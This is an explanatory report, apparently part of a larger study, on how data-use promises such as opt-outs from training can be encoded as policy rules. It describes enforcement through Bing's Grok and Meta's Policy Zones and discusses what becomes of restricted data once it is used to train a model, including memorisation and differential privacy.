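The table shows the verdicts on five jobs, assuming that OptOut and its counterpart for users who allow training are at the same level under Chat.

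| Job | Data label | Lines 1–4 only | All eight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the chatbot | Chat:OptOut | Deny | Deny |
| Train the chatbot | Chat:OptOutRated | Deny | Allow |
| Train a safety classifier | Chat:OptOutFlagged | Deny | Allow |
| Compare two finished models | Chat:OptOut | Allow | Allow |
| Train the chatbot | Chat (setting unknown) | Deny | Deny |

The last row is a safeguard. A chat with a missing setting might belong to someone who opted out, so it overlaps with line 3 and the checker denies the job. If the data has also lost the Chat label, the rule won't stop the job.

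### Vague words

Some policy sentences contain almost nothing to encode as a rule. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, point out that when a company writes that it "may" use information for some purpose, it warns users but does not limit itself. In Legalease the sentence would become an ALLOW clause, which has no effect in a policy that already allows everything else. "May" matters when it weakens a prohibition, as in "We may use flagged chats to train safety models," which is how a company would announce lines 6 and 7.

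"Improve our services" is harder to classify. Training a chatbot improves a service, and so do fixing faults, testing new features and studying which users are likely to cancel. If whoever writes the rule puts all of these under ImproveServices, hardly any internal use will break it. European regulators gave a similar sentence, "We may use your personal data to develop new services", as an example of poor practice, because readers can't tell what the services are or how the data will help. *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies* (2024) quotes the guidelines, which were adopted in 2018. A programmer has the same problem as those readers, so it's probably best to ask whoever wrote the commitment for a list of the uses they have in mind.

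### What makes a use "for" a purpose

Even a precise purpose such as TrainModel is only a name someone has attached to a program. Sen and colleagues assumed that these names were correct. Tschantz and colleagues tried to define what would make them correct. Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

Their example is a physician who takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice, which the physician owns, for a specialised test. The physician says this was for treatment, but profit is another possible motive. An auditor would ask whether the test could have helped with the diagnosis. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, sending the record was redundant, because the physician could have reached the same diagnosis without it. But an action can be for a purpose without being strictly necessary.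 If either of two specialists could have helped, sending the record to one of them was still for diagnosis.

Tschantz and colleagues formalise this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. The model has a set of states, such as the patient's condition and what the physician knows, and a set of actions. A reward r gives a number for how well each action serves the purpose in each state. A plan σ picks an action for every state, and its value starting from state q is

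V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states q′, t gives the probability of each, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The auditor works out which plans have the highest value and discards those with redundant steps. If none of the remaining plans could have produced the recorded actions, the actions were not for that purpose.

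This method can rule a purpose out, but it usually can't prove that someone had a particular purpose, since the same action may fit several. P allows only certain purposes, so an auditor who rules out every one of them has found a violation. T forbids using data for training, so ruling out training would show that the developer had complied, but failing to rule it out wouldn't show that training happened.

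The method also assumes that people plan well and that the auditor has a realistic model of their options. These assumptions are hard to meet at a company with thousands of engineers, who often have several purposes for the same action. An engineer might open a chat log both to fix a fault and to look for good training examples. Tschantz and colleagues found that such mixed purposes make the analysis considerably harder.

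*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) defines a purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks in a permitted order. In the paper's example, a company with permission to use email addresses for "communication" could send either bills or advertisements, whereas a workflow for billing would contain only the billing tasks. Enforcing this while the system runs takes a lot of computation, because each time an employee asks to perform a task, the system has to work out whether people with the right permissions can still complete the remaining tasks. Even with just one rule requiring different people to do two of the tasks, this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases.

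A newer approach puts purposes into the programming language. In *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming*, Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues (2026) present PurPL, in which the type of each piece of data includes the purposes for which a program may use it. The program can grant or revoke purposes as it runs. For example, a hospital's program might allow a research trial to use a patient's obesity status. If a programmer then passes the trial the patient's infection status by mistake, PurPL rejects the program before it runs.

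If PurPL were applied to T, a training function would accept only chats with the purpose "training". But users opt out by clicking a switch while the software is running, and PurPL can't yet handle consent that isn't known beforehand. It also misses indirect leaks. For example, a program could test whether a patient is married, set a new variable to "true" or "false" accordingly, and publish that variable. Montas and colleagues have tried PurPL only on small examples, and they haven't yet proved that the programs it accepts will respect the data's purposes.

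### When the policy changes

A company that changes its policy still holds data that it collected under the old one. Under Anthropic's August 2025 terms, for example, chats that users haven't resumed still follow the earlier opt-in rule. Keeping the old rule file in version control is not enough to handle this, because the checker has to know which version applies to each chat. The label could record it. Alongside the new rule, the policy would then keep a clause for the old data:

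```
DENY DataType Chat:OldTerms
     UseForPurpose TrainModel
EXCEPT
  ALLOW DataType Chat:OldTermsOptIn
```

If a user resumes an old chat, a program has to replace the chat's label. A training job that reads both old and new chats will fail the check until someone separates them. Each revision of the terms adds clauses, so a developer that makes several revisions a year could end up with a long list.

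Legalease can help a company decide when to drop an old clause. Sen and colleagues define one policy as weaker than another if it can be made from the other by broadening a permission or loosening or removing a prohibition. They proved that a weaker policy allows everything the original did. So if the old policy is weaker than the new one, the company can apply the new policy to all its data without breaking earlier promises about use. If the new policy is weaker, the company must keep applying the old rule to the old data. Sen and colleagues could also run a proposed policy over several weeks of Bing's past data in about ten minutes to see which programs it would affect.

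### Translation by language models

Writing rules by hand takes effort, which has limited earlier schemes. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, created P3P, a format for publishing websites' privacy policies in machine-readable form. Jain, Dhanasekaran and Diab (2025), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, report that few sites used P3P and that it was marked obsolete in 2018. They think the work of encoding policies by hand was likely one reason. Language models can now do much of that work, and several teams have measured how well they do it.

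Most of the accuracy figures are for access-control rules, which state who may do what with which records. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model translate such rules from plain sentences into Rego. Of the policies their system accepted, 95.3% compiled, meaning that Open Policy Agent could read them. Later that year, in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, they counted a translation as correct only if it compiled, met style rules, and passed tests of both what it should allow and what it should deny. By this stricter measure, 50.3% of 372 translations were correct, compared with 15.3% when they gave the model a single simple prompt.

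In many of the failures, the code ran without errors but gave people too much access because a model had left out a prohibition, dropped a condition such as "for their team", or changed "the assigned nurse" to any nurse.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports much better results, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran tests on finished code, while Habib and colleagues judged whether the extracted rules matched the meaning of each sentence. Their language model fills in a fixed form for each sentence, recording who may or may not do what, to which resource and under what condition, and an ordinary program converts the form into rules. Of 714 sentences from four public datasets, 95.7% produced faithful rules.

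To find the remaining errors, the system writes each rule back into English and asks a language model whether the original sentence states it. This check and a few simpler ones sent 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, to a person for review. These included 26 of the 31 errors, so five would have gone unnoticed. In an earlier study by the same group, checks on the structure of the rules alone caught only 9.2% of the errors that the researchers had planted, such as a rule giving access to a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only an identifier.

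Commitments such as T are probably harder to translate than these sentences, because they often don't name the system or records involved, and their exceptions may be on another page. Some tools for privacy policies are designed to avoid guessing at missing details. *AudAgent* (2025) has a language model convert a policy into a structured form and write "not specified" wherever the policy omits a detail. *Privacy as Permissible Operations* (2026) also treats missing details as unknown, and uses fixed rules to make the final decision on compliance. An accurate translation of T would contain quite a few unknowns.

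A correct translation can also fail once it is installed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a rule based on a wrong assumption about the data may never match anything and produce no error. If the Rego rule for T looks for "chat_opted_out" and the warehouse writes "training_off", every training job will pass.

People therefore have to approve the translation before anyone relies on it. In Habib and colleagues' design, a person reviews the flagged rules and accepts or corrects the draft before the system enforces it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also call for human validation where security is critical. One reviewer is unlikely to be enough for a data-use commitment. A lawyer can decide whether a rated chat counts as an exception but may not know that the warehouse uses a different label, while an engineer would know about the label but shouldn't decide what the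 developer has promised. Both also work for the developer, which benefits from a narrow reading of its promise. Publishing the rule would let users and regulators see which reading the developer had chosen.

### Tracing a sentence to code

Reviewers also need to find the code that a sentence governs. The part of this link between the sentence and its rule is easy to maintain. Sen and colleagues designed Legalease so that each clause corresponds to a clause of the English policy, and the same people can update both together. Habib and colleagues' system labels every rule with the identifier of the sentence it came from, so a company that rewrites a sentence can look up which rules to revise.

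Linking rules to existing code is harder, since programmers usually wrote the code without the policy in mind. Edwards, Weichel and Rashid (2016), in *Inferring semantic mapping between policies and code*, built a tool that looks for language shared by the policy and the code, assuming that programmers name things after what they do. They compared its matches with matches people had made by hand for two social networks, Diaspora and Friendica. The tool scored 70% and 78% on F1, a measure that combines how many of its matches were right with how many of the true matches it found. That would help someone decide where to start reading, but the tool would miss a training program whose name and variables contain no words about chats, users or consent.

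Another approach starts from the code. *Compliance Traceability*, by Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, describes a tool that analyses an iPhone app's code and drafts privacy policy statements from it. If the code uses the camera, for example, the draft discloses that, and the developer can adjust the text. Policies drafted this way should leave out fewer practices. The tool can detect such uses because Apple requires apps to use particular functions and permissions to access the camera or the user's location. A program that assembles training data needs no such permission and may just read a table in the company's data warehouse. The program's code may not show whether that table contains opted-out chats, because that depends on where the rows came from.

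## How can such rules be enforced across a company's data pipelines?

A table's rows are hard to trace to their source because different teams often own the app that collected the data, the program that wrote the table and the program that reads it. Companies can enforce data-use rules with access lists, data lineage or information flow control, and some use all three.

### Access lists, lineage and information flow control

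An access list controls which people and programs may read a dataset, but not what they do with the data afterwards. *Picachv* (2025), which presents a system for enforcing data-use rules in analytics, makes this criticism of database access controls. For example, an engineer who may read opted-out chats to fix faults might save a cleaned copy. The copy is a new dataset with its own access list, and if that list includes the training team, they can use the chats.

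A company can enforce such rules by storing the data for each purpose separately and checking regularly that nobody has mixed them. Meta reports in its introduction to Policy Zones, the system it now uses, that it once relied on access lists and simple "if" statements in its code. These became impractical once privacy requirements covered dozens of systems.

Data lineage is a record of which datasets, programs and models each piece of data came from and went to. Engineers used to compile it by hand, but Meta (2025) describes automating the work by combining static analysis of code with a tool called Privacy Probes. The tool samples the data entering a web request and the data that the request writes to logs and databases, then compares the two. For example, if a user enters "Atheist" as their religion on Facebook Dating and "Atheist" appears in a log, the tool records a flow with high confidence.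 If a list of two religions goes in and the log receives only the number 2, the tool finds no match and records a low-confidence flow for a person to review. An AI developer would have the same difficulty matching safety scores and summaries to the chats they came from, because they don't repeat the chats' words.

Lineage shows data flows that have already happened, so someone still has to examine the lineage map and act on it. Meta's map has billions of connections, according to a talk listed in USENIX's *PEPR '26 Conference Program* (2026), the schedule of a privacy engineering conference.

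Information flow control keeps labels attached to data as it is copied or transformed, and blocks flows that the labels forbid. The engineer's cleaned copy would inherit the label of the original chats, and a training job would fail if it tried to read that copy. But labels that govern only where data may go are not enough to enforce data-use commitments. As Montas and colleagues point out, information flow control cannot distinguish two flows made for different purposes, such as reading a chat to fix a fault and reading it to train a model. The company therefore also has to record each program's purpose. Before any of this, it has to find and label the data, which can be most of the work.

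### Guessing the labels at Bing

When Sen and colleagues built Grok, the system that supplied labels for Bing's policy checks, several thousand developers had already written millions of lines of unlabeled code. Asking them all to add labels would have required new training and review procedures across the company, so the researchers had software guess the labels and then asked a few developers to confirm the most useful ones.

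The researchers started from a log of every job on Bing's data-processing cluster. The log showed who ran each job and which files it read and wrote, so they could draw a rough map of the data flows. Grok labeled each job's purpose by the team of the person who ran it, so a job run by someone on the abuse-detection team was labeled "abuse detection". The researchers gave these labels low confidence because a team can also do other work.

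Grok identified data types by the column names in the code. The researchers went through about 150,000 column and variable names from one day's jobs and wrote around 40 search patterns and 400 exact matches. One pattern gave the label "Email" to any column with "email" in its name. This was often right, but `emailResponseRate` holds a number and `emailProvider` holds a provider's name, so the researchers also wrote about 2,500 exceptions. This work took one person a week.

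Grok then spread the labels through the map. If a program computed one column from another, the new column received the old one's label unless it already had a more certain one. If a column received two equally certain labels, Grok used the closest broader term that covered both. This worked well because Bing's engineers wrote their jobs in Scope, a restricted language in which the code shows which columns are used to compute others. Grok didn't analyse the workings of custom functions, so it treated every input as affecting every output.

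The aim was non-interference, meaning that restricted data has no effect on a given output. Grok tested for this by looking for any path from the restricted data to the program. If a complete map showed no path, the data could not have affected the result, but data with a path might still have had no effect, so some of the reported violations would be false alarms.

Finally, the researchers looked for the source file whose confirmed labels would spread furthest, asked the developer who wrote it to check its labels, spread the corrected labels and repeated these steps. Twelve teams checked an average of 18 nodes each. After that, 60% of the graph, about 28 million nodes a day, had high-confidence labels for data types.

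The cluster ran more than 77,000 jobs on an average day, and about a fifth of the code changed each day. Grok took 20 minutes a day to build the graph. Labelling four weeks of data use and checking it against the policy took another 10 minutes. A team of five set up the whole system.

The 60% figure counts nodes in the graph, so it doesn't measure what share of Bing's personal data had the right label. The rest of the graph had only low-confidence labels or none. Sen and colleagues had no set of known correct labels to compare with Grok's, so they could not estimate how many violations it missed. They acknowledge that Grok gave only weak protection against developers who deliberately added false labels or chose misleading names. It also could not detect sensitive information that a program had inferred from ordinary data, unless someone had labelled the result.

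Grok listed possible violations, with the most certain first, but did not block anything. Auditors followed up the listed violations, though Sen and colleagues do not report how many turned out to be real.

Grok could also help with commitment D, that deleted chats are erased within 30 days. Bing's developers had three ways of making sure that data was deleted on time, but only one of them appeared in Grok's logs. The researchers had Grok trace each piece of data back to when it first appeared, calculate its deletion date and label it "Expired" two weeks before that date. If a program used data with this label, auditors could ask the team how it planned to delete the data. An AI developer could use the same method to find programs that still read deleted chats, but it would not reveal a copy in a backup that no program reads.

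### Checking flows as they happen

Policy Zones can block a forbidden data flow before it happens. Meta uses it on the servers that handle requests from apps and in its data warehouse, which mostly runs scheduled queries. Meta explains the warehouse version in a separate post, using the example of data about messages, which includes delivery times but not the text of the messages.

In Policy Zones, an engineer attaches a label called an annotation, such as MESSAGING_DATA, to the program that logs the data. A central file lists the purposes that each annotation allows, and Meta restricts who may create, attach or remove annotations. Derived data must be at least as restricted as its source, so a table computed from messaging data needs the MESSAGING_DATA annotation too.

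Suppose an engineer writes a query that reads the message log every day and saves the number of messages each user sent. Policy Zones handles it in four steps:

1. A parser reads the query and extracts its input tables, its output table and the operations that connect them.
2. The Policy Evaluation Service compares these with the annotations. It checks that every input allows the query's purpose and that the output table has the required annotations. It can also check that the job has filtered the data by users' consent.
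3. If the flow passes, the service issues a signed token that records the context of the decision.
4. The token travels with the query to the Warehouse Permission Service, which controls access to the tables and uses the token in its own final check.

The token supplies information that an access list lacks. Before Meta added it, the permission service received separate requests to read one table and write to another, with nothing to show that the second table would contain data from the first.

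If the output table lacks the annotation, the engineer gets an error message that suggests fixes. If the use is allowed, the engineer annotates the output. If it isn't, Policy Zones blocks the flow. If the output contains none of the restricted data, the engineer can have the flow reclassified so that the output doesn't need the annotation.

Turning on these checks for existing data could break thousands of jobs at once. Meta therefore starts a new requirement in logging mode, in which Policy Zones records violations but lets the jobs run. Its tools simulate the effect of a new annotation and "suspend" the flows that enforcement would break, which apparently means exempting them while engineers work through them. Once enforcement is on, Policy Zones denies any flow with an unresolved violation, including flows that developers add later. Someone checking a commitment would need to know when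 enforcement began and which exemptions were still open.

Meta says Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of flows a day, and checks users' consent trillions of times an hour. These figures don't show how often the system makes the right decision, and Meta's posts on Policy Zones don't report how many forbidden flows it has blocked or missed.

The automatic checks don't cover all of Meta's processing. The parser reads SQL, the standard language for database queries, but engineers can also process small datasets with ordinary programs. Meta has built separate checks for some of these programs and uses the older method of keeping the others apart from the rest of its data. Some systems still use simple checks in the code. Meta says that when data moves between its servers and its warehouse, the requirements of one version of Policy Zones are "eventually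 mirrored" in the other, so there may be a delay before the second version applies them.

### What Meta had to change

*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a summary of a talk by a Meta engineer, lists three early approaches that the company tried and later had to redesign. One passed policies automatically from service to service, another used a single policy for every privacy requirement, and the third ran the checks for every data store at a single point on the server. Marsala says that all three seemed sound and made the system faster to build, but that gaps appeared later.

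According to Meta's introduction to Policy Zones, annotations under a single policy conflicted when data subject to different requirements came together, and engineers found the conflicts hard to resolve. Meta then gave each requirement its own annotation and rules. The checks also used too much computing power at first for Meta's busiest systems, but several rounds of changes made them ten times more efficient.

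The warehouse team made a similar change to its rules. The original policy language could express complicated exceptions, much as Legalease can, but engineers struggled to work out why a flow had failed. Meta replaced it with plain labels and moved most of the exceptions into reclassification. The rules became easier to understand, but an auditor would now have to read the reclassification decisions as well to learn everything that Meta allows.

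### Where the labels come from

Policy Zones shares a weakness with Grok, because its checks depend on the data being labelled correctly. Meta has far more data to label than Bing had. Meta (2025) reports more than 100 million schemas, or descriptions of how data is organised, across more than 100 data systems. Its software samples the data and predicts what each field contains, but it may need more context to decide, for example, whether a 64-bit number is a time or a user's identifier. Developers then confirm or correct the predictions, though Meta can apply high-confidence predictions automatically.

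Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a newer system that also uses language models. Fixed rules classify about 85% of the items, and a language model handles the rest, which are new or ambiguous. The model receives a summary of the evidence, such as where the data came from and which team owns it. This helps it classify a field called "age", which might be a person's age or the number of seconds a server should keep a temporary file.

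Meta removes any existing privacy label from the evidence so that the model can't copy it. People review a set of reference labels for testing the system, and they must approve any new rule that could reduce protection. Meta warns against judging such a system by its overall accuracy, because if sensitive data is rare, a program that classified everything as harmless would be right most of the time.

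These precautions should reduce errors, but Meta acknowledges that a wrong classification spreads to everything that depends on it. When harmless data is misclassified as sensitive, a job fails and an engineer has a reason to investigate, but when sensitive data is misclassified as harmless, the job runs normally and nobody has an obvious reason to check.

Labelling also takes expertise. Kirti (2025), in *Using GenAI to Accelerate Privacy Implementations*, says that Meta's size and the specialist knowledge required have made adoption difficult, and that the company uses generative AI to help engineers annotate data and review flows. According to USENIX, Kirti and a colleague discussed a language-model tool that helps turn written requirements into controls at the June 2026 conference. They said its possible failures include misinterpreted requirements and gaps in lineage.

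### Labels that spread too far

Labels can also end up on data that doesn't need them. Suppose a query reads opted-out chats only to count how many arrived each day. The table of daily totals inherits the label, and so does any report that uses the totals. A chart of server traffic may then have the same restrictions as the chats. Engineers call this label creep. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), the summary of a talk by another Meta engineer, lists it among the main challenges in designing the system.

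Reclassification, an approved decision that derived data no longer needs its source's label, stops the label from spreading further. Meta sets the conditions for reclassification separately for each annotation. It may accept a review by human experts, a decision by another of its privacy systems, or a transformation that protects privacy, such as one that uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the results.

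Deciding whether to remove the label is easy for daily totals but harder for opted-out chats from which a program has removed names and addresses. If a reviewer thinks these chats are no longer covered by commitment T, the promise not to train on opted-out users' chats, the reviewer can remove the label, and every later training job will then be allowed to use the text. The checks will work as designed, but many users would consider the promise broken.

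Opt-outs add another difficulty because each one applies only to a single user's data. *SHAI* (Elnikety, Garg and Druschel, 2018) points out that Grok applies the same policy to all data of one type. If a table contains chats from thousands of people, a single label on its text column cannot show which of them opted out. The developer could store opted-out chats in a separate table, label each row, or look up each user's choice when a job runs, as Meta does with its consent checks.

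Elnikety and colleagues report that tracking every value through a running program can add tens or even hundreds of percent to the computing work. An earlier system, Thoth, tracked only what each program read and wrote. It reduced the capacity of a small search service by about 3.5% at 300 queries a second per machine, and by more than 23% at 3,000. SHAI avoids most of this overhead by making the likely checks in advance and checking at run time only when something unexpected happens.

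Speed matters less when a developer is assembling training data, since no user is waiting for an answer. But Thoth's simpler method also causes label creep. If a program reads one restricted file and then writes ten others, all ten inherit the restriction, even if they contain none of the restricted data. SHAI also has the same weakness as Grok against deliberate misuse, because its designers aimed to stop accidental leaks rather than theft by insiders.

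### Checks on training jobs

Training code is harder to analyse than a database query because it is usually a long Python program, and even its author could not say exactly how one chat affected the finished model. Meta therefore tracks only what goes into a training job and what comes out, by connecting the Policy Evaluation Service to the functions that training programs use to read data and save models.

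A training job inherits the annotations of any dataset it reads and passes them to the temporary tables it creates and the model it saves. A later job that starts from that model inherits them too. Meta gives the example of a spam filter trained on messaging data. Engineers register each model under a "model type" that states its business purpose, and the spam filter's type has the MESSAGING_DATA annotation. The service checks that the data may be used for this purpose and that the model receives the annotation.

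Meta compares this to checking a query without checking each row it reads. A job that loads a table of chats but uses only the timestamps gets the same restrictions as one that trains on the full text. The check also relies on declared purposes, as Fides does, so an engineer could register a job as training a spam filter and then train a different model. Engineers can override the annotations the system infers, so an auditor should ask to see those overrides and find out who approved them.

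In October 2025 Meta described how it had extended this infrastructure to generative AI, using its AI glasses as an example. When a wearer asks the glasses what building they are looking at, the glasses send data to the Meta AI app. Lineage tracks the interaction from Meta's web servers to its logs and warehouse, then into training jobs and the model versions they produce. For calls to a language model, it also records the model version, input and output. Meta uses this lineage map to decide where to place Policy Zones.

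For data inside one of these zones, a training job starts only if every dataset it uses is permitted for the job's purpose. Otherwise engineers have to fix the problem first. Other programs watch for new or changed jobs. These controls are close to what commitment T would require, provided that the company has labeled every opted-out chat.

### Two routes into a model

Suppose an AI developer installs such a system and promises T with no exception for rated answers. It keeps opted-out chats in a table of their own, `chats_optout`. The table has the annotation OPTED_OUT_CHAT, which allows engineers to use the chats for fixing faults but not for training. The developer's map shows two routes to its chatbot:

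```
chats_optout -> clean_text -> training_set -> chatbot
fb_events -> scorer -> chatbot
```

In the first route, an engineer runs `clean_text`, a program that removes duplicates and formatting errors. Its declared purpose is fixing faults, so it is allowed to read the chats. It saves the result as `training_set`, which inherits the chats' OPTED_OUT_CHAT annotation. A colleague who doesn't know where the text came from then submits a job to train the chatbot on it. The evaluation service compares the job's purpose with the annotation and denies the request.

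The second route starts with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When a user presses one, the app sends the rating to the server with a new copy of the question and answer. A different team built this feature, and its program stores the data in an unlabelled table called `fb_events`, with columns called `ref`, `val` and `ctx`. Another job uses the table to train the scorer, a model that predicts which answers users will like. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores.

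| | Chat text | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the first table | OPTED_OUT_CHAT | None |
| Label on what the next job saves | OPTED_OUT_CHAT | None |
| Request to train the chatbot | Denied | Allowed |
| Entry in the log | Training job blocked | Training jobs permitted |

The check catches the first route but misses the second, because every job on the ratings route has a valid token. The second route still breaks T, since opted-out users' conversations have influenced the chatbot through the scorer.

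Grok would probably have missed it too, because names like `ctx` don't match any obvious pattern. A tool like Privacy Probes wouldn't necessarily help either, because it compares data within a single web request. The chat and the rating arrive in separate requests here, so it would find no connection between `chats_optout` and `fb_events`. Software that samples the contents of tables has a better chance, since it might detect that `ctx` contains text written by users. The developer would still have to look up which of those users had opted out.

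An auditor could find the problem by following the lineage map back from the chatbot to the scorer and then to `fb_events`, and opening that table to see what it contains. Asking for every unlabelled dataset that contributed to the model would turn up the table even if the auditor had no reason to suspect it.

The developer could also refuse to train on any dataset that has no label. That would have stopped the scorer, but it would also have stopped many harmless jobs until their owners labeled the data. Owners might choose whichever label gets the job running soonest, so someone else would need to check a sample of their choices.

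Some developers, including OpenAI, reserve the right to train on rated chats. Those terms would permit the second route, but the developer should still label the table. Otherwise its log can't show whether a job went ahead because of the exception or because nobody knew what the data was.

### What outsiders learn

Meta's posts describe how Policy Zones works, using simplified code and made-up examples. They do not identify which of Meta's public promises have an annotation, or which of those annotations Meta enforces. The October 2025 post refers to "transparent and verifiable privacy guarantees", but contains nothing a reader could use to verify one. The tokens are signed so that Meta's own services can check them, and producing signed evidence for outsiders would take further work.

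The posts are still useful evidence of what is possible. Meta's engineers have spoken publicly about designs that failed, which makes it more believable that they built and used the system. A company that says it can trace data from its warehouse into a particular version of a model will also find it hard to tell a regulator that it doesn't know which tables it used to train that model.

None of this shows that Meta keeps users' chats out of training. Policy Zones enforces the rules that Meta gives it, and in 2025 King and colleagues found no clear way for Meta's users to opt out. If Meta makes no such promise, it has no reason to create a label for it. If another developer promises T and says it has a similar system, an outsider could ask which label represents the promise, when enforcement started, which exemptions are open, who has removed or overridden the label, and which unlabelled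 datasets went into the current model. The developer could answer most of these questions from its own records without revealing any chats, though the outsider would have to take the answers on trust.

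## What happens to a data-use rule once data has been used to train a model?

Meta's Policy Zones can stop a training job before it starts. If the job goes ahead, it produces a file of parameters, also called weights, and no part of that file corresponds to any one chat. After training, engineers can therefore apply a data-use rule only to the whole model.

### Two datasets and one model

Suppose a developer trains a model on public web pages, which anyone may use, and on chats from a hospital that is a business customer. Commitment P allows the developer to use the chats only to provide the hospital's service. Under information flow control, the model takes the stricter of the two datasets' labels, which is the hospital's. Everything the model writes, including a poem for someone with no connection to the hospital, then counts as hospital data.

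This follows from how training works, even if it seems excessive. For example, a model might have a single parameter, w, which it gives as its answer to every question. Training sets w to the average of the data. The web pages supply the numbers 2 and 4, and the hospital supplies 9. The model answers 3 if it is trained on the web pages alone and 5 if it is trained on both datasets, so the hospital's number changes every answer.

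A large language model has billions of parameters, but they mix in a similar way. At each step, the training program takes a batch of b examples and computes each example's gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the model's error on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts all the parameters together:

w_new = w_old − η · (1/b) · Σ gradient(w_old, xᵢ),

where xᵢ is an example and η sets the size of the step. The next step starts from the new parameters, so the first batch influences every later one.

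*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) defines non-interference for such systems. If two datasets are identical in the items a group of users may see, the system must give each possible output the same probability with both, for every question from that group. A chatbot would probably name Paris as the capital of France with or without the hospital's chats, but if the chats move the probability of that answer from 99.90% to 99.91%, the property fails. The definition in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) also covers all queries, so a tester can't establish non-interference by trying a sample of prompts.

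Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that only people with access to the whole training set could safely use a model trained on it. In the example, those people work at the hospital. If the developer adds a bank's data, there may be nobody entitled to see all of it. Meta can accept inherited labels on a spam filter, which has one purpose, but a general chatbot serves everyone. This obstacle is mathematical, so better records would show which datasets went into the model but wouldn't separate each dataset's effect on the weights.

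### How much a model keeps

Under the strict rule, one chat's influence counts as serious even when it is tiny. Research on how much specific training text a model retains (memorisation) gives some idea of how large that influence can be.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained matching pairs of models. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and chats inserted up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) memorized less of the inserted text than models trained on 100 billion. Models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but retained more of it when it appeared only in the last quarter. Models with 8 billion parameters memorized text from fewer copies than those with 1 billion. After 16 copies of a biography,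 an 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing personal detail almost every time when given most of the rest of the biography.

A private chat usually exists in one copy, which should make it harder to memorise. But developers probably use many chats late in training, when they turn a general language model into a chatbot, and timing affects memorisation. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), small experimental models needed to see a new sequence fewer times to learn it as training went on, and the largest, with 57 million parameters, learned some sequences after seeing them once. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the memorisation rate rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size.

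Commercial models can retain very long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked two models to continue a Harry Potter novel and recovered 76.8% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, nearly word for word. Most of the paper's experiments with other books and models recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is a poor guide to how much models retain of private chats, because the web contains many copies and quotations of the novel.

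Models reproduce less of their training data in ordinary use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose full training data they could search. The longest match between a model's output and the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompts were everyday sentences, and 25 to 32 when they were the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did with those openings, but most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

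Most individual chats used in training probably leave no passage that anyone could recover from the model. A developer can test for exceptions, but Wei and colleagues caution that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

### Leaving the data out

The surest way to keep commitment T, that opted-out chats are not used to train models, is to remove those chats before training. In the one-parameter example, if the hospital's number never reaches the training program, the model answers 3 whatever that number is, so non-interference holds. The checker then has to examine the pipeline rather than the weights. The main obstacle is missing records, such as the label that the table of rated chats lacked.

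Exclusion can't help a user who opts out after a model has trained on their chats, as Anthropic's terms acknowledge.

A developer can also keep restricted data out of the shared weights but still use it for the customer it belongs to. Wutschitz and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, using collections of scientific articles. One was to train a separate model for each group of users, using only data that everyone in the group may see. This satisfies non-interference, but each additional group needs another model. The other was retrieval, in which a program looks up documents the user may see and passes them to a shared model with the question. Retrieval gave the same guarantee with better results. It also adapts quickly to changes in access, because the program stops retrieving a document for an employee who may no longer see it.

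This arrangement suits commitment P well. The hospital gets answers based on its own files, and only those answers need the hospital's label. The developer still has to label the logs where it stores the answers, or the answers could end up in a later training set.

### Limiting the data's influence

Differential privacy lets the data in but limits its effect. During training, a program caps how much each example can contribute to a step, then adds random noise. Because of the noise, training twice on the same data gives different models, so the guarantee is about probabilities. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

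Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The first number, ε (epsilon), controls how far a probability can be multiplied, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance.

For example, suppose that if one of Ana's chats is left out of training, there is a 10% chance that the finished model will say she has diabetes when someone asks. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, training on the chat can raise that chance to at most 10% × 2.718, or about 27%, and can lower it to no less than 10% ÷ 2.718, or about 3.7%.

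The "record" here is a single chat. If Ana contributed k chats, the multipliers compound and ε becomes kε:

| Ana's chats in the training set | Multiplier | Highest the 10% chance can go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 74% |
| 3 | 20 | 96% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% |

(From three chats onwards, the tighter limit comes from the opposite event. The 90% chance that the model does not give this answer can't fall below 90% divided by the multiplier.)

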